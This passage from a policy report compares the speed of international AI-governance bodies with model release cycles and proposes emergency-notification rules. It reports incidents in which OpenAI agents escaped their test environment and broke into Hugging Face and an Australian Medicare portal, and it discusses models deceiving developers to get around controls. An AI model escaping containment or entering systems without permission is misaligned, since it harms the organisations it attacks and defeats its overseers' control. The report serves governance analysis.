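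Membership in the organisation might appeal to countries that want training, cheaper models or a say in standards, none of which requires access to dangerous findings. Its value for testing depends on whether China would let foreign members examine a Chinese model before release. If it did, they would get access that no foreign government is publicly known to have received from a Chinese developer, and the United States would find it harder to argue that such access is impossible. If China offered only finished models and training courses, members would learn no more about the next Chinese model than they could by downloading it.

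## How fast international bodies decide compared with model releases

Skilled testers and good secrecy rules are of little use to an international body that reaches its conclusions too late. Stokel-Walker notes that the UN works more slowly than AI companies, but the speed required depends on the task. Making rules usually takes years, publishing an assessment takes weeks or months, and an emergency can require a decision within hours. An organisation that took years to agree on a treaty may still be able to act under it that quickly.

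### How long a model stays ahead

Between February 2024 and June 2026, a model that set a new record on Epoch AI's index of general ability held its lead for a median of about seven weeks. The 30-day American review before release would last more than half that long.

Dividing the length of a process by seven weeks gives a rough idea of how often the lead changed hands while governments were working.

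| Process | Period | Weeks | New records at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Global Digital Compact (September 2024) to first report (July 2026) | 92 | 13 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Summit (May 2023) to company questionnaire (February 2025) | 90 | 7, counting only from February 2024 |
| The Network | Statement of intent (May 2024) to first meeting (November 2024) | 26 | 4 |
| EU code of practice | First drafting meeting (September 2024) to final text (July 2025) | 40 | 6 |

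The true counts are probably lower, because a few unusually long leads would raise the average without changing the median. A new record also does not always bring a new danger, and being overtaken does not make a model safe. The counts matter more for assessments, which describe particular models and go out of date as better ones appear, than for rules, which can apply to future models.

### Making rules

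The UN took 92 weeks to go from promising a scientific panel on AI to publishing the panel's first report, and it spent most of that time setting up the panel. On 22 September 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised the panel and a dialogue on AI. They took another 338 days to agree on how the two bodies would work, and passed the resolution on 26 August 2025. The experts' term began 170 days later, on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara. They published their first report on 1 July, after 139 days. The experts' work therefore took about a fifth of the total time, and the UN will not have to repeat the setup for the next report.

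The G7 agreed on its text much faster. Its leaders started the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and endorsed the code of conduct for developers that October. But 15 months passed before the OECD launched its questionnaire for companies, and another 15 before the second version came out.

The Network was also quick at first. In Seoul in May 2024, governments announced their intention to form it, and they held its first meeting in San Francisco six months later. But the Network did not publish its first guidance for outside evaluators until 2026, at least 13 months after that meeting.

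The EU had the hardest task because its code of practice supports a binding law. Drafting began on 30 September 2024, and the AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025. The final text came out on 10 July, ten weeks late. The Commission could not enforce the underlying rules until August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act.

These cases do not show that small groups make rules much faster than large ones. The G7 spent five months on a voluntary text, but the full scheme took almost as long as the UN Panel's report. How much a text requires of companies and governments seems to matter at least as much as how many governments negotiate it.

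A rule that is slow to change can still work if it is broad enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the Salisbury attack was illegal even though members did not add Novichok agents to the convention's lists until 20 months later. Similarly, a rule that required developers to test any frontier model before release would not need rewriting every seven weeks, though one that named specific tests probably would.

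Governments can also make rules quickly after a shock. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until 28 April, after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months later, at the IAEA, governments adopted a convention requiring states to notify other states of nuclear accidents that could affect them. It came into force a month after that, but it required little beyond a warning and some basic facts. After the Second World War, governments seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear work to an international organisation, according to historical research reviewed by Hatz. That plan failed as the Cold War began, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead.

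The incidents of 2026 may be a shock of this kind, but the UN's calendar has changed little. Biometric Update reports that the General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, to build support ahead of the Global Dialogue in May 2027. Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan diplomat who helped create the Panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that their mandates come up for review only in 2027 or 2028. He added that any member state can introduce a resolution before then. Governments could therefore move faster, but they would need the votes, and probably American support if the resolution concerned American models.

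### Publishing assessments

The UN Panel's July report came out five days before the first session of the Dialogue, which met on 6 and 7 July according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. Delegations had little time to study a report with 386 references. Someone who consults an annual report on a random day will find it six months old on average, and the frontier record may have changed three or four times since publication.

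The Panel said in a press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Maria Ressa, one of its chairs, made the same point to reporters, according to The National. Faster publication would only partly help, because the Panel also waits for broad scientific agreement.

The Panel can work much faster on a single subject. OpenAI and the American evaluator METR published their reports on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August 2026, and the Panel released its brief on 21 September, 26 days later. UK AISI needed about as long to test the open-weight model GLM-5.2, although it had to produce its own evidence. A universal body can therefore publish an assessment in less time than a typical model holds the lead, at least when others have already investigated the subject.

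Speed had some drawbacks. The Panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Tucker and colleagues questioned why it had chosen this incident over others. One plausible reason is that two companies and an outside evaluator had already published so much about it. A body that must work quickly from public material will tend to study well-documented incidents, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

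### Deciding in an emergency

International organisations can act much faster when a treaty already specifies who decides, by when, and what happens if they do nothing. When one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requests a challenge inspection of another, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it. Stopping it takes 31 votes, and the Council must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, and the inspected country must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

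Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection would go ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members voted for it. The Council would have 96 hours to decide. If it approved the inspection, the team would have to reach the country within six days of the original request.

Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. The organisation's director-general consults a committee of experts but decides alone whether to declare an emergency, without a vote of the member states.

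| Procedure | Who decides | Deadline | If nobody acts | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection | 41-member council | 12 hours to stop it | The inspection goes ahead | No known request since 1997 |
| Test-ban inspection | 51-member council | 96 hours to approve it | No inspection | None, because the treaty is not in force |
| Nuclear accident notification | The state where the accident happened | Immediately | Other states must detect it themselves | In force since 1986 |
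| Health emergency | WHO director-general | 24 hours for the state's report, none for the declaration | No declaration | Several declarations since 2009 |

Even the UN General Assembly, which has 193 member states, can act within a week when enough governments want it to. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and on 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw. The resolution was not legally binding.

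No comparable rule exists for AI. Neither the resolution that created the UN Panel and the Dialogue nor the Network's mission statement sets a deadline for warning other governments. For the power-grid finding, a treaty could let international staff send a warning unless a large majority of a council objected within 12 hours. A single government could then delay the warning only by withholding the finding.

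### How news of the Hugging Face breach travelled

Hugging Face knew about the attack on its systems before OpenAI, the company responsible, did. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July, while Hugging Face's co-founder, Thomas Wolf, told Reuters that the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. The earlier date is probably when OpenAI's agents began trying to escape their test environment. A council that had started a 96-hour decision on 11 July would have finished on 15 July, two days after the attack ended, so the people who run the computers have to be the ones who contain an attack this fast.

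On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know which model was behind it. Two of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI realised its agents were responsible only after reading this announcement. The two companies first spoke on 20 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI said that Reuters' account contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July statement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Both accounts could be true if the team had noticed the activity before it knew whom the agents had attacked.

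The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). The OECD added an entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), to its press-based incident monitor on 25 July.

The UN Panel's brief came 62 days after OpenAI's statement. The detailed reports by OpenAI and METR did not exist for the first 36 of those days. The brief is meant to inform the Dialogue's session in May 2027, when governments can next discuss the subject in a full session, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). That session will take place about ten months after the attack, and most of the delay comes after the Panel finished its work.

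The law may not have required OpenAI to report the breach to anyone. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines laws in California, New York and Illinois that list the same four kinds of reportable incident. Three of these require actual harm. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition would be the hardest to meet. They add that a developer might not know whether an incident qualifies until somebody has investigated it, even though reporting is meant to produce that information.

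### The email about Medicare

The Australian case was much slower. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released on 23 November.

OpenAI found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its public address for reporting security problems.

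Nobody at the agency noticed the email that day. Staff found it during a daily inbox check at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September and began to verify the flaw the following Monday. The agency told the Australian Cyber Security Centre on 15 September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia's Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September while attending the UN meetings in New York.

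| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | Up to 54 |
| From then until OpenAI told Services Australia | At least 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and the institute knew | 9 |
| From then until the public announcement | About 5 |

OpenAI was therefore responsible for about 83 of the 97 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to give the affected agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Citing the Guardian, the article adds that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for more details on 22 September, eleven days after reading the email. Albanese criticised the company for the delay and for using a public mailbox. His government also began reviewing its own processes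 for AI incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The UN Panel published its brief three days before Albanese's announcement. OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for more than a month, and parts of the Australian government had known for ten days. But the panel works from public disclosures, so it could not have included the breach in its brief.

### What a faster forum could have changed

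In both cases, most of the avoidable delay came before any international body could have known it had anything to decide. An AI council able to vote within an hour would not have shortened the 92 days it took for the Australian institute to hear of the Medicare breach. Better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened the first 54 days, and a legal deadline could have shortened the next 29.

The EU's code of practice already contains such deadlines. A company that follows it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. If a similar rule had applied in Australia, and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 17 August, more than three weeks earlier than it did. The deadline would not have covered the time before OpenAI learned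 that its model was involved.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could require a simple notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident. This would have addressed OpenAI's reason for waiting. An early notice may be wrong, so recipients would need to treat it as provisional. But a government can check its own server without a complete explanation of how the agent got in.

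OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory, a program that other organisations also use to manage software packages. An international warning would have been more useful if the same flaw had existed in those organisations' systems. OpenAI reported the flaw to the vendor, and a network of national contact points could have helped spread the warning once the vendor had a fix. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Stokel-Walker that incident monitoring is a good task for the UN because incidents cross borders and each country would otherwise have to build its own system.

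Unlike in both incidents, the testers in the power-grid case know about the danger as soon as they have interpreted the result, so international delay would matter much more. Suppose UK AISI needed two weeks of a 30-day access window to test the model and another week to check the result and get permission to share it. If a council then took 96 hours to approve a warning, grid operators would have five days to prepare before the window closed. If the institute had to wait for the next session of the Dialogue, the model might have been on sale for months by then.

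### Standing powers and preset thresholds

Supporters of a universal body can reply that its size need not make it slow. Members could delegate emergency decisions to a small council or an official, and agree in advance on what should trigger a warning. Governments have accepted such arrangements for chemical weapons and public health, though it is less certain whether the powers work in practice.

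The World Health Organization has taken very different amounts of time to declare international emergencies under the same rules. The United States reported its first cases of a new H1N1 flu on 18 April 2009, and the director-general declared an emergency seven days later. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, the director-general declared one on 8 August, 138 days after the organisation published Guinea's report of an outbreak. An official who can act alone may still wait because the evidence is unclear or because affected governments fear economic damage.

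The 12-hour rule for chemical inspections has a different weakness. The 12 hours start only when a government requests an inspection, and doing so means openly accusing another member, which may then request one in return. This probably helps explain why no government is known to have used the procedure. An AI body could avoid the problem by requiring developers and institutes to report certain facts automatically, so that a report would not be an accusation.

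Good thresholds must be easy to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* proposes a scale of warning levels for loss of control over AI, from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (fundamental failure of the mechanisms that keep it under control). A shared scale would help officials in different countries understand each other. But experts could argue for weeks about whether control had fundamentally failed, just as lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's agents had been deceptive. A better trigger for a first notice is "an AI agent entered another organisation's computers without permission", because an engineer can usually establish that within hours, and experts could assign a level afterwards.

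For dangerous-capability findings, the trigger could be a test result, such as a model reaching the control systems of a simulated electricity company in at least two attempts out of ten. This would be quick to apply but would need regular updating as tests become easier for new models. The members could leave the updates to a technical committee. Similarly, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation, and the Commission can change that amount without a new law.

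Small groups and national governments can also be slow. At Évian, the G7 leaders discussed a platform for sharing security risks. The Paris declaration came 145 days later, a slightly longer gap than the UN Panel had between the start of its term and its first report. Australia belongs to the Network and has its own AI institute, but the institute did not hear about an intrusion into Australian government systems until more than a week after the email arrived.

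A single government can act much faster than any of these bodies when it has the legal power and is willing to use it. The June directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 three days after its release. No international organisation could currently act that quickly. But users everywhere lost access for 18 days, and the government never published the evidence behind the directive. An international council with the same power would need a way to review an emergency order soon after issuing it. For instance, the order could expire after a week unless members voted to extend it.
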